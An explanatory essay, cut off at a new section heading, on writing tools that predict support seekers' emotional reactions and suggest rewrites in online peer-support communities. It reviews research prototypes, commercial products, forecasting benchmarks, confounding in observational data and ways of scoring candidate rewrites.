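# Writing tools that predict and steer recipients' emotions in online support communities

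## What are these tools, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Some writing tools read a message before its writer sends it, estimate how it will make the reader feel, and suggest different wording. They are a form of what researchers call AI-mediated communication, in which a program modifies, extends or generates messages on a person's behalf. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, a chat app for couples that catches verbally aggressive messages before they are sent and proposes gentler ones. Couples know each other, but in an online support community the writer and the reader are usually strangers, the reader is in distress, and the writer is a volunteer.

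An online support community is a forum or app where one member, the support seeker, posts about a problem, often anonymously, and other members comment. Reddit hosts many, including r/depression, r/Anxiety and r/SuicideWatch, while TalkLife and 7 Cups were built for this purpose. The seeker is the recipient of the comments and may reply to one. That reply is the most direct sign of how the seeker felt about the comment.

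The people who answer are peer supporters, ordinary members who are mostly untrained, some of whom have been through something similar. Many members never answer. For *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people who knew these communities. Eight described themselves mainly as observers, and in interviews they attributed this to discomfort with writing supportive replies.

That discomfort is reasonable, because a kind comment can easily go wrong. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) built HAILEY, a writing assistant for peer supporters, and explain it with an example in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. A seeker posts, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day." A supporter drafts, "Don't worry! I'm there for you."

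The draft is not unkind, but by writing "Don't worry!" the supporter tells someone who has just described a worry to stop having it. The rest would fit under almost any post on the site, and nothing shows that the supporter took in the part about the job. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways in which well-meant replies fail: they do not acknowledge what the poster is going through, offer generic reassurance, play down the distress, or give advice that does not fit. The draft fails in at least two of these ways, though a lecture about time management would arguably have been worse.

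Sharma and colleagues describe highly empathic conversations as rare on TalkLife and Reddit, and they point to supporters' lack of training. Of the 300 TalkLife members in their trial, 95 had no earlier experience of online peer support. In the LLUMI study, crowd workers gave real comments from r/SuicideWatch an average of 2.9 out of 5 for empathy. These raters had not written the original posts, so the score doesn't measure how empathic the comments felt to the people who received them.

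### How much the tool takes over

Programs vary widely in how much they help a supporter write a comment. Those that help least only label the emotional tone of the draft and leave the rest to the supporter. Such a program might label "Don't worry! I'm there for you" as "friendly" or "reassuring", which would be accurate but not very useful.

A reaction forecast uses the post and the draft to estimate what emotion or behaviour the seeker will show in their next reply if the supporter posts the draft unchanged. In the example, it might rate irritation as more likely than gratitude. (This forecast is invented; HAILEY does not make one.) Unlike a tone label, the forecast can show the supporter that a friendly sentence may get a bad reaction from this particular person.

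A rewrite suggestion proposes specific wording. In HAILEY, a pop-up above the text box offers the supporter help. If the supporter clicks it, the program suggests changes, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change with one click, edit the result, express the idea in other words, or ignore it. The replacement seems clearly better than the original, since it acknowledges the seeker's trouble before the message offers company. The added question is riskier, because a seeker who has already talked to their boss would be getting one more piece of advice that does not fit.

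The tools that do the most can write the whole reply. PeerPen, a writing assistant in a mock-up of Reddit, has a "Generate" button that drafts a complete comment from the seeker's post and an "Improve" button that suggests local changes to what the supporter has written. Two of the 15 participants said that when the program wrote most of the text first, they only proofread it or cleaned it up. For this reason, Kim and colleagues argue against treating "AI-assisted" as a single category. They consider checking a person's comment, changing one phrase and writing the whole comment to be different kinds of collaboration, even when the final text looks similar.

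The most relevant tools here are in the middle of that range, especially those that predict how a support seeker will react to a comment and also suggest a rewrite. With only a prediction, a writer who was already struggling for words may learn that their comment is likely to be taken badly but get no help improving it. The prediction is still needed because a rewrite alone improves the comment by some general standard of good support, without checking whether this seeker is likely to take it well.

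A combined tool would run as a loop. It would read the post and the supporter's draft, forecast the seeker's reaction, and generate a few alternatives. It would then forecast the reaction to each alternative and keep those that make a target emotion, such as relief or calm, more likely. The supporter would see the remaining suggestions beside the draft and decide what to do with them. HAILEY has no such loop. Its suggestions are meant to make the comment more empathetic, regardless of how the seeker then feels.

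### Tone, reaction and feeling

A message's tone is easily confused with the reaction it causes. A reader can judge tone from the text alone, but the reaction depends on the recipient, including how their week has gone, their history with the writer and how many people have already told them not to worry.

Makers of writing software know that describing a message's tone is different from predicting how a reader will react, but they still blur the two. Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant, contrasts "You screwed up and now our invoice is wrong" with "It looks like there's a mistake on the invoice", and says the accusatory version is more likely to upset a colleague. It also concedes that a writer cannot control how someone reacts. Yet its phone keyboard has shown labels that describe the text, such as "Confident", "Admiring" and "Formal", under a heading that reads like a prediction,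 "How this may sound to readers".

Empathy can similarly be divided into expressed empathy, which raters or a program find in the words of a comment, and perceived empathy, which the recipient feels on reading it. A comment can score well on expressed empathy but produce little perceived empathy, for instance if the recipient has already read three that evening that open with "It must be a real struggle!" Sharma and colleagues measured only expressed empathy, citing safety. In defense of this choice, they point to psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes. That research is fair support for using the measure in a clinic but weaker support for applying it to a stranger's two-line comment, because a therapist has many hours to follow through on an empathic sentence and a commenter may never write again.

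The emotion expressed in a message can differ from what its writer feels. A supporter who accepts the suggested phrase "It must be a real struggle!" may feel real concern or may be barely paying attention. A seeker who answers "thanks, that helps" may be relieved or just polite. A reaction forecast predicts the seeker's next reply, so even a perfect forecast would not show whether the seeker feels better.

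Writing tools can widen this gap by themselves. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked language models to polish messages that human readers had already rated for emotion. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Polishing lowered an openly hostile comment's toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.01 on a trained classifier. The same model also made messages read as more distressed at every level, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation at the calm end of the scale. If seekers polish their posts too, supporters may be responding to a mood that the tool helped create.

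Polishing damaged some signals more than others, though. A classifier kept 95% of its accuracy when ranking polished messages by empathy, but 42% when ranking them by toxicity. Chen and Chen also treat readers' consensus on the original message as the sender's true state. Their results therefore show how polishing changes the impression a message gives, but can't show what the sender privately felt when writing the original.

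### What exists in late 2026

The idea of an emotional assistant inside the keyboard is almost ten years old. Huang, Labetoulle and colleagues (2017) released *MoodSwipe*, a phone keyboard with a coloured bar above the keys. Each time the user pressed the space bar or paused for half a second, the program guessed the message's emotion and coloured the bar to match one of seven categories, such as red for anger, yellow for joy and navy blue for sadness. When a user typed "Why don't you come?", the bar turned red. Swiping to sadness brought up "Ohhhh why cannot you come?", and the user could press a button to replace the original message with it.

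MoodSwipe found these suggestions by searching about 162,000 real chat messages for a similar exchange in which the reply carried the chosen emotion. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers rank each user's actual message against two suggestions, one matched to an emotion and one not. On average, the actual message ranked highest. For comfort, the matched suggestion beat it 28.7% of the time and the unmatched one did so 28.4% of the time, so matching the emotion made almost no difference. MoodSwipe labelled the sender's emotion and suggested other wording, but it did not estimate what the reader would feel.

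Labelling and rewriting have since become ordinary consumer features. Grammarly's browser extension detects tone on any website where a user can type, and shows the result behind an emoji in the corner of the text box. Grammarly says tone detection requires at least 150 characters, so the supporter in the running example would get no label for "Don't worry! I'm there for you.", which has 31. A paid feature also flags sentences whose tone a reader may misinterpret and offers what Grammarly calls "emotionally intelligent" rewrites, intended for the workplace.

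Messaging apps have since added writing tools too. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) describes a feature, off by default, that rewrites a draft in a style such as professional, funny or supportive. The "supportive" style is close to what a peer supporter wants, but the feature applies it without guessing anything about the recipient. Apple used to provide rewrite buttons on the iPhone, such as "Friendly" and "Professional". 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reported that a new system had replaced them, in which users describe the change they want in their own words. Apple now advertises that Siri can draft text, comment on what the user has written, and match the user's tone in Messages and Mail.

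Two products claim to consider how the reader might react. One is Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, which can review an email for tone, clarity and "reader sentiment" and suggest changes. Microsoft says this coaching considers how a message could come across to its recipients, which is a loose kind of forecast. Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes a button that applies all the suggestions at once.

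The other product is Reader Reactions, from Superhuman, the company that Grammarly is now part of. The user picks a reader, such as a manager or a client, and the program simulates how that person might interpret the text. According to Superhuman's *Reader Reactions user guide*, it predicts the main points the reader will take away, the questions they will have and the places where they may get confused, and then offers revisions. Users can also build profiles of people they write to often, as Grammarly's *Predict your impact with Reader Reactions* describes. The product is already on sale and combines forecasting with rewriting. However, it forecasts comprehension, such as whether a client will ask about the deadline, rather than emotional reactions, such as whether someone in distress will feel brushed off.

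In support communities, the rewriting part of these tools exists as research prototypes. Sharma and colleagues recruited participants for the HAILEY experiment on TalkLife but ran the trial on a separate site with a similar interface, although *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) places the experiment on TalkLife itself. PeerPen ran in a mock-up of Reddit and used language models from the LLUMI project. Neither of its two buttons shows the supporter a prediction of how the seeker will react.

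Real people seeking help have nonetheless received AI-assisted messages. Neville writes that the peer-support service Koko used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite messages to people seeking help without their informed consent, and that a public outcry followed. Neville also interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, and found that some used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or look for ways to respond. One pasted in excerpts of real conversations. Trans Lifeline, by contrast, states that machine learning does not shape its support. Outside crisis work, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people for *From Content to Strategy*. All had asked AI how to handle a conversation, often a difficult one with someone close to them, and they typically then used their own words.

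As of December 2026, neither TalkLife nor 7 Cups appears to run a tool that both forecasts a support seeker's emotional reaction to a comment and rewrites the comment accordingly. There also seems to be no published trial of such a tool in any live support community. A member of r/depression can already use a general-purpose writing assistant in the comment box, but its makers designed it for emails and invoices.

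## How well can a program predict the emotion of the next reply?

In mathematical terms, a reaction forecast is a conditional probability:

p(emotion of next reply | conversation so far, draft)

The vertical bar means "given". For the post about the stressful job and the draft "Don't worry! I'm there for you", a program might output 45% gratitude, 30% sadness, 15% irritation and 10% for all other emotions (these numbers are invented). If the supporter changes the draft, the program recalculates the percentages for the same thread.

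The difference between those two sets matters more for a writing tool than either set alone. A program can forecast accurately from the post alone, since people who write desperate posts tend to write sad replies, but such a program would not help anyone choose between two drafts.

### How old threads become training data

Forums contain many ready-made training examples. Wherever a seeker posted, someone commented and the seeker answered, a program can take the post and comment as input and learn to predict the emotion of the answer. If the seeker with the stressful job had answered "easy for you to say", that answer would be labeled with an emotion such as anger.

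Human annotators are too slow to label millions of replies, so large datasets mostly get their labels from a word list, a trained classifier or a language model. The forecaster then learns to predict the labeller's output, including its mistakes. Good labellers also disagree with each other. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three recent language models labelled 705 messages from people seeking support, choosing among 38 emotions. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.62 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With labels like these, even an excellent forecaster would fall well short of a perfect score.

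A fair test must also withhold information from later messages. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) limits the program's input to the messages and speakers up to the point of the forecast, plus the current emotion label if the researchers declare it. This rule is easy to break by accident because some programs read the whole dialogue in both directions before turning each message into numbers, so the numbers for earlier messages contain information from later ones.

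The same paper distinguishes a change in emotion between consecutive messages, whoever writes them, from a change between consecutive messages by the same person. A program for support threads has to use the second definition, because under the first, a cheerful comment on a sad post would count as an emotional shift before the seeker had replied.

### From Twitter to mental health forums

Hasegawa, Kaji and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting and Eliciting Addressee's Emotion in Online Dialogue*, linked 5.5 billion Japanese tweets into about 310 million dialogues. To label tweets by emotion, they wrote around ten clue expressions for each of eight emotions, such as "glad" for joy and "frustrating" for anger. They ignored a clue if it was negated, hypothetical or part of a question, so "I'll be happy if it rains" got no label. Human checkers agreed with at least 93% of the labels for every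 emotion. But this method labeled the reply in only about 6.5 million of 646 million exchanges, or 1%.

Their classifiers used short word sequences from the response and the emotion it seemed to express. On 1,099 test exchanges, the average F1 was 0.497. (F1 combines the share of a program's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.) Adding the same information about the recipient's earlier message raised the average to 0.567. Using both messages, the program predicted the right emotion out of eight in 620 cases, or 56%, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common emotion.

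In that test, five workers wrote responses intended to produce a particular emotion, and pairs of workers judged whether they would. No one in the test had received a message, so the score measures how well the program matched people's guesses about how a reader would feel.

Hasegawa and colleagues also generated responses meant to produce a chosen emotion, by treating replying as translation from a tweet into a response. For each target emotion, they trained a model on responses that had come just before that emotion in real dialogues and blended it with a general model. For 396 test tweets, both judges accepted 92 of the blended models' responses as likely to produce the target emotion, compared with 74 from the general model alone. The paper's successful examples include "Maybe still OK," a response to "Do you get desperate?" that was meant to inspire trust.

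The word counts and phrase translation are now outdated, but the method of making data from old dialogues is still used. Silveira, Silva and colleagues (2021) applied a version of it to Reddit in *Predicting User Emotional Tone in Mental Disorder Online Communities*. They started with 141,835 threads posted in 2017 in r/depression, r/SuicideWatch and the equivalent forums for anxiety and bipolar disorder, and used 63,117 of them. Each of these had a comment from someone else and a later comment from the thread's author, with less than 24 hours between consecutive messages. The researchers also shortened or dropped threads where the author had become active in another thread.

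Silveira and colleagues took their labels from VADER, a program that uses a word list and rules to score a text's emotional tone from −1 to +1. A neural network read the post and comments in order and predicted the tone of the post author's last comment. When trained with the usual error measures, the network learned to predict close to the average tone for everyone, so the researchers gave more weight to errors on rare, extreme tones.

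By that weighted measure, the network's average error was 0.34 in r/depression, against 0.44 for a baseline that averaged the tone of the thread, and 0.43 against 0.51 in r/SuicideWatch. By the ordinary measures, a standard decision-tree method did best, because its predictions stayed even closer to the average. Silveira and colleagues consider those predictions useless in practice. That is reasonable for a tool that has to spot bad reactions, but the decision-tree result also suggests that these methods all failed to predict much of the ordinary variation in replies.

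A live tool would probably do worse than these scores. Silveira and colleagues mixed threads from the whole year before splitting them into training and test sets, because splitting by date gave higher errors, but a live tool always works on threads newer than its training data. Every example also stops at the author's last comment, and nobody reading a live thread knows whether the next reply will be the last.

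### Feelings that people do not write down

Both of these projects predict the emotion in what a person writes. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2024), in *Forecasting Implicit Emotions Elicited in Conversations*, tried to predict the emotion that a person feels. In their example, someone says "I wonder if we can make it", and the listener, now worried too, answers "Well, we'll be alright". A forecaster trained on written replies should predict optimism here, which matches the reply but misses the listener's worry.

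The labeled data came from dialogue in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, in which annotators had marked listeners' emotions as positive, negative or neutral. After training on this data, the language model Llama 2 reached an average F1 of 27.7% on the positive and negative cases, compared with 10.0% for random guessing. When it saw only the latest line of dialogue, it scored 12.4%. Smaller models predicted written emotions better than felt ones, although the written emotions came from a different dataset.

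Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 27.7% is also a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 could do. The benefit of seeing the earlier conversation is more likely to hold for newer models. The labels are a bigger problem because they record what annotators inferred about sitcom characters, and the actors try to make those characters' feelings obvious.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The most systematic tests of conversational forecasting have been on arguments. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from r/changemyview, a debating forum. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. After each message, a model estimated the probability that the conversation would end this way and raised an alarm if the estimate passed a threshold. ConvoWizard, a tool that warns people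 about tension while they write, uses this kind of forecast.

The most accurate model, Gemma 2, was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for an older type of neural network and 50% for a coin toss. It flagged 76% of the conversations that turned hostile and 34% of those that did not. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem where hostility is rarer. If 5 in 100 conversations turned hostile and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 36 of them, about 4 correctly.

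Gemma 2 was also poor at detecting when a conversation had calmed down. It withdrew an alarm correctly in 8.4% of all conversations and wrongly in 6.6%. A tool that suggests calmer wording needs to detect this reliably to determine whether the new wording helped.

In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) came closer to forecasting a reaction by testing predictions of how one person responds to one reply. They collected 5,723 Reddit exchanges in which someone posted hate speech and another user objected. The original poster returned without further hate speech in 47% of exchanges, returned with more in 20%, and did not return in 33%. In predicting whether the poster would return, the best version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for a fine-tuned Llama 3. The comparison may not be fair, because the published averages imply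 that returning posters made up about half of BERT's test cases and over two-thirds of Llama's.

Current language models can predict the emotion of the next reply without special training. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a seeker's profile, the dialogue so far and the seeker's previous emotion, then asks for the single most likely next emotion, with an explanation. The paper uses these predictions to steer simulated seekers, so they aren't checked against real people's replies. No one seems to have published a score for how well a late-2026 model predicts real seekers' replies to comments in a support forum.

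### Distress changes slowly

A forecaster for support conversations also has to beat a simple rule that predicts a distressed person will still be distressed in their next message. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with people who identified as Black or African American. They used a small language model to label each message with one of 37 emotions. After a negative message, the texter's next one was also negative 84.1% of the time and positive 14.9%.

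A program could therefore predict the next reply's emotion correctly about five times in six after a negative message without reading the volunteer's words. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) calls this a "persistence barrier" and focuses instead on detecting changes from the current emotion. Only forecasts of those changes are useful to a writing tool.

The 84.1% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the labelling model had access to earlier messages when it labelled each new one. Gong and colleagues chose this setting because it gave more coherent sequences, although labelling each message alone was slightly more accurate.

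Most of the conversations improved by the end. About 91% began with a negative message from the texter, and 71% ended with a positive one. Gong and colleagues sorted the conversations into five patterns, including early improvement, late improvement, a steady decline in distress, and distress that stayed high to the end. Each pattern covered 19% to 22% of the conversations. All the texters had filled in an optional survey afterwards, so people who left in frustration are probably underrepresented.

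The emotion of the next reply is a poor measure of how good a comment is. When volunteers asked a question, distress in the texter's next message rose slightly on average. Gong and colleagues do not conclude that questions fail, because a question invites someone to say more about what is wrong. A tool that chose wording to make the next reply as happy as possible would tend to steer supporters away from asking questions.

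The supporter's general approach also predicts little about the next message. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong and colleagues examined 1,300 chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters, and sorted the supporters' messages into eight strategies, such as asking a question, offering reassurance or making a suggestion. The choice of strategy accounted for 1.9% of the variation in how distress changed by the next message. After accounting for the seeker's current distress and the stage of the conversation, knowing the strategy reduced uncertainty about the next level of distress by 0.039 bits. (A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.) Exact wording could matter more, since a thoughtful reassurance and a clumsy one count as the same strategy. Still, there is some reason to doubt forecasts of large gains from changing a phrase or two.

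### Which comments go with feeling better?

Researchers can also look for features of comments that tend to come before a good reply. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of Linguistic Signals on Cognitive Change in Support Seekers*, using data from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. From 565,813 comments in its mental health section, they obtained 12,868 pairs of a supportive comment and a reply to it. They then used a classifier to label whether each reply showed "cognitive change", which in practice meant the support seeker seemed to feel better. The classifier labelled 5,439 replies as showing change and 7,681 as not showing it, but these counts add up to 13,120, which is 252 more than the number of pairs.

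The odds of a good reply were 2.4 times as high for comments with the most positive tone score as for those with the most negative, with the other measured features held fixed. Each extra first-person word was associated with 13% higher odds, and each extra word about the present or future with 35% higher odds. The odds were slightly lower for comments with more specific words and for those with more function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions.

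"Intimate" comments did much worse, although Li and colleagues had expected them to do better. The researchers suggest that a supporter who describes similar troubles may bring back the seeker's own bad memories. But their measure of intimacy counts words about family, friends, sex, work, money, the body and health, as well as swear words, so "Have you tried talking to your boss?" would probably score as more intimate than "Don't worry! I'm there for you."

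Another possible explanation is that someone who posts about a serious illness will get comments full of words about health and the body, and also has less reason to write a cheerful reply. Li and colleagues controlled for things like the comment's length, its likes and how long it took to arrive, but not for how serious the seeker's problem was. They also did not test in a live community whether changing comments in these ways would help anyone.

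### Why a good forecast can give bad advice

A hypothetical forum shows how badly this can go wrong. It has 100 posts about mild problems and 100 about severe ones, each with one comment. The seeker replies positively 70% of the time on mild posts and 30% of the time on severe ones, whatever the comment says. Supporters find it easier to be warm about mild problems, so they write warm comments on 80 of the mild posts and 20 of the severe ones.

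| | On mild posts | On severe posts | Positive replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm comments | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| Other comments | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |

Warm comments get positive replies 62% of the time and other comments 38%, even though warmth has no effect on the replies. A program that read only the comments would learn these percentages. Its forecasts would be accurate on new threads as long as supporters kept choosing their words the same way.

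Now suppose that a tool uses the forecasts to make the other 100 comments warm. Those posts would still produce the same 38 positive replies, so the total would stay at 100 out of 200. Someone who took the forecasts to show the effect of warmth would have expected 24 more. The forecasts were right about which comments come before positive replies, but they didn't predict how changing a comment would affect the reply.

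Statisticians write the second quantity as p(reply | thread, do(draft)), where "do" means that someone sets the wording regardless of what the supporter would have chosen. It can differ from the ordinary forecast whenever something affects both the supporter's words and the seeker's reply, as the severity of the problem does in the invented forum.

Letting the program read the post would fix the invented example, since it could compare warm comments with other comments on mild posts alone and find 70% for both. Real threads are harder because a post shows only part of the seeker's situation. A supporter may remember the seeker from last month or have exchanged private messages with them. The error can also go the other way. If the most skilled supporters choose the most desperate posts, the program may learn that skilful comments lead to sad replies.

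There is good evidence that posts shape the comments they receive. Xu, Aljanaideh and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Expression in Breast Cancer Support Seeking*, analysed 23,633 threads from a breast cancer forum and scored the emotions in each opening post from 0 to 10. Replies were on average about 9 words shorter for each extra point of sadness and about 9 words longer for each extra point of anger. Someone studying how replies affect patients could therefore easily mistake the effect of the patient's mood for the effect of a long reply. Professionals' results can be misread in the same way. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), which examined a large crisis counselling service, notes that outcomes depend heavily on which texter a counsellor happens to get.

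### What the data leave out

All of these datasets have the least data on the people a support tool should worry about most, because a seeker who reads a comment, feels dismissed and closes the page leaves no reply to label. The Zhihu study yielded one usable pair for every 44 comments collected, and Silveira and colleagues used fewer than half of their threads. Some seekers stop replying for harmless reasons, such as going to bed. But if blunt comments drive away the people they hurt, the remaining replies will come mostly from people who didn't mind, and a forecaster trained on them will underestimate the harm bluntness does.

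A reply's tone score can also misrepresent how its writer feels. Silveira and colleagues give the example "Thank you. I am much worse now", which a tone program may score as positive because of the thanks. They removed common polite phrases from their data and found that the scores barely changed, so this problem seems to be small on Reddit. Scores can still be misleading, though. In the last message of a thread, one r/SuicideWatch poster thanked the commenters and reported no longer thinking about suicide, but still being "on the edge" and depressed. VADER scored that message at 0.88, close to the maximum. The network had predicted −0.92, which counted as one of its worst errors but may have been closer than VADER's score to how the person felt.

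Sarcasm caused some of the errors that Hasegawa and colleagues found. One Twitter user envied another for having phone calls every day, and the other replied, "I envy you have a lot of time 'cause no one calls you." The program predicted sadness, but the intended emotion was anger. Current language models handle sarcasm far better than word counts do, but even a human reader may be unsure whether a short comment from a stranger is sarcastic.

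Dialect makes emotion labels unreliable for some groups. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets with varying numbers of features of African American Vernacular English. Black annotators fluent in the dialect labelled the tweets with the most features. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. Labels can also be too hopeful. On Crisis Text Line, a texter wrote that they felt alone and that almost nobody but their son understood. The labelling model classified this as "hopeful", apparently because it mentioned someone who understood.

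Cultures also differ in how openly people show distress and in what counts as a polite answer, and a program trained on one forum will learn that forum's habits. Translation does not solve this problem. For example, Gong and colleagues translated Mandarin counselling dialogues into English before labelling them, and warn that this may have obscured differences in emotion.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

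Measuring the effect of a rewrite requires choosing the wording at random. In a community whose members had agreed to take part, supporters could write drafts and receive a suggested rewrite of each one. They would approve both versions before posting, so that no wording they rejected would appear under their name. For each thread, the program would then randomly choose, with equal probability, to post either all of the drafts or all of the rewrites. It would choose once per thread because a seeker may get several comments, and their reply can't be attributed to just one.

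With enough threads, coin flips would spread mild and severe posts evenly between the groups, along with everything about the seekers that no program can detect. In the invented forum, both groups would get positive replies about 50% of the time, and the apparent benefit of warmth would vanish. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 55%, a study would need roughly 1,600 seekers in each group.

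The researchers should ask every seeker how they feel shortly after they read the comments and again about a day later, whether or not they reply. They should also report how many people in each group never answer, since a rewrite that drives people away could otherwise look like a success.

The same experiment could test the forecaster. The program would record its forecasts for both versions before the coin toss, and the researchers would later check whether the rewrites with the largest predicted gains had helped the most. A forecaster that does well on every benchmark above could still fail this test.

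## How does the tool choose what wording to suggest?

A tool that combines forecasting with rewriting has to make a forecast for each alternative wording, check how much of the draft's meaning it keeps, and discard any wording that looks unsafe. It then shows the supporter the best remaining option.

In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) built much of such a tool for everyday messages, like haggling over a vase or replying to a spouse in an argument. For each situation, the language model GPT-4 wrote three pieces of ordinary advice and one "unorthodox" piece. It then wrote three messages for each piece of advice and three for each pair of pieces, making 30 candidates. Finally, it simulated the recipients and compared the candidates two at a time, because language models tend to give very similar scores when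 they rate messages one by one. The tool suggested the candidate that did best in these comparisons.

About 20 people rated each message from 0 to 10 for how well it would serve the writer's goal. Across eight situations, the chosen messages averaged 6.44, compared with 5.50 for messages that GPT-4 wrote without these steps. But the simulated readers matched the human ratings much better in some situations than in others. They agreed with the ratings in 78% of comparisons about sharing secrets but only 41% of comparisons about a dating profile, where guessing at random would give 50%. The dating profile that the program chose scored 5.05, below the candidates' average of 5.41.

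A tool that generates more candidates is more likely to find good wording, but its forecast for the wording it picks is also more likely to be too high. Suppose that 30 rewrites each have a 50% chance of getting a positive reply, and that the forecasts are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the 30 forecasts would average about 60%, so the tool would predict an improvement that doesn't exist. With three rewrites, the highest would average about 54%.

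Something similar may have happened with the vase. The message GPT-4 ranked highest offered to promote the seller's work on social media in exchange for a discount. People rated messages with this offer 5.56 on average, compared with 6.20 for the other candidates. When Liu and colleagues removed the offer, agreement between the simulated and human readers rose from 53% to 69%.

### How much of the draft survives

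The tool also has to decide how far it may depart from what the supporter wrote. One simple way is to give each candidate a score:

score = p(positive reply) + w × similarity

The first term is the forecast probability that the seeker's next reply will be positive. Similarity measures how close the candidate's meaning is to the draft's, from 0 to 1, and w is a weight that the designer sets. Here is how this could work for the post about the stressful job, with invented numbers:

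| Candidate | p(positive reply) | Similarity | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: "Don't worry! I'm there for you." | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Light edit: "It must be a real struggle! I'm there for you." | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.97** |
| Full rewrite: "You're so strong for keeping going in a job like that. I really hope tomorrow is kinder to you!" | 0.61 | 0.55 | **0.72** | 0.89 |

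The tool suggests the full rewrite at w = 0.2 and the light edit at w = 0.5. It switches between them at a weight of about 0.26, and above 1.2 it would leave the draft unchanged. The seeker, the supporter and the forecasts are the same in every case, so the designer's choice of weight determines how much of the supporter's wording is kept. The full rewrite also drops "I'm there for you", which was the only thing the supporter had offered to do.

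A designer could instead set a minimum similarity to the draft, such as 0.8, and choose the candidate with the best forecast among those that meet it. This stops the tool from choosing a rewrite that strays too far from the draft just because its forecast is very good. It works badly when the draft is "Just get over it", because little of that message is worth keeping.

Either method needs a program to measure how similar two texts are. A common approach is to turn each text into a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. This measure is crude, so "I can talk tonight" and "I can't talk tonight" may come out as very similar, though the difference would matter a lot to a seeker waiting for a message.

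The tool should reject unsafe wording outright instead of treating safety as a third term in the score. Otherwise, it could suggest a dangerous sentence because the forecast was good enough. The unchanged draft should also stay among the candidates, so that the tool can suggest nothing when no alternative is better.

### Training on an empathy score

Most published systems use a model trained in advance to produce wording that scores well on some measure, rather than searching for the wording with the best forecast. The choice of measure largely determines what the model suggests.

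In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained PARTNER, the model behind HAILEY, to maximise an empathy score. They based it on GPT-2, an early language model. PARTNER edits a comment one sentence at a time. It takes the seeker's post and two sentences of the comment as input, selects where to insert or replace a sentence, and writes the new one. It can also stop editing.

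For its first lessons, the researchers took very empathic comments from TalkLife, deleted an empathic sentence from each, and trained the model to put it back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out edits, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring edits more likely. The formula was:

reward = 1.0 × rise in empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity

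A separate classifier, about 80% accurate, scored empathy from 0 to 6. It gave up to two points each for expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the seeker's experience, and asking about that experience. Fluency had by far the largest weight, but its scores were small fractions, so it added roughly 1.4 points to the reward for a typical rewrite, compared with about 1.6 for empathy. Sharma and colleagues chose the weights by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each term.

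The formula doesn't measure how close a rewrite stays to the draft. Its coherence term covers only whether a new sentence fits with the sentences around it. Sharma and colleagues wanted PARTNER to make as few changes as possible, and they gave it an option to stop editing to help with this. Even so, the number of edits averaged 97% of the length of the original comment. Another model, BART, averaged 75%, but its rewrites were slightly less empathic than the originals.

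PARTNER raised the empathy score by an average of 1.64 points. The classifier that produced this score also supplied the reward during training, so the rise mostly shows that the training worked. Better evidence comes from six graduate students in clinical psychology, who found PARTNER's rewrites more empathic than those of four rival models. However, they preferred human experts' rewrites to PARTNER's about 80–90% of the time.

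A comment can score high on empathy by guessing what the seeker is going through. To illustrate the task, Sharma and colleagues use a seeker who can't deal with "this part of my bipolar". Their improved comment begins "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!", but the seeker never said which part it was. A seeker in a depressive episode would see that the supporter had guessed wrong. In another example, a seeker hopes not to have lost their only two best friends, and PARTNER adds the question "What caused you to break?" Asking about the seeker's experience would probably raise the classifier's score, but this question assumes that the friendship is over.

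As a basic safety measure, the researchers removed every post that matched a list of unsafe patterns, such as "commit suicide", from the training data. This filter does not check what the model writes, and it would miss a seeker's post about hoping not to wake up tomorrow.

### Training on votes and ratings

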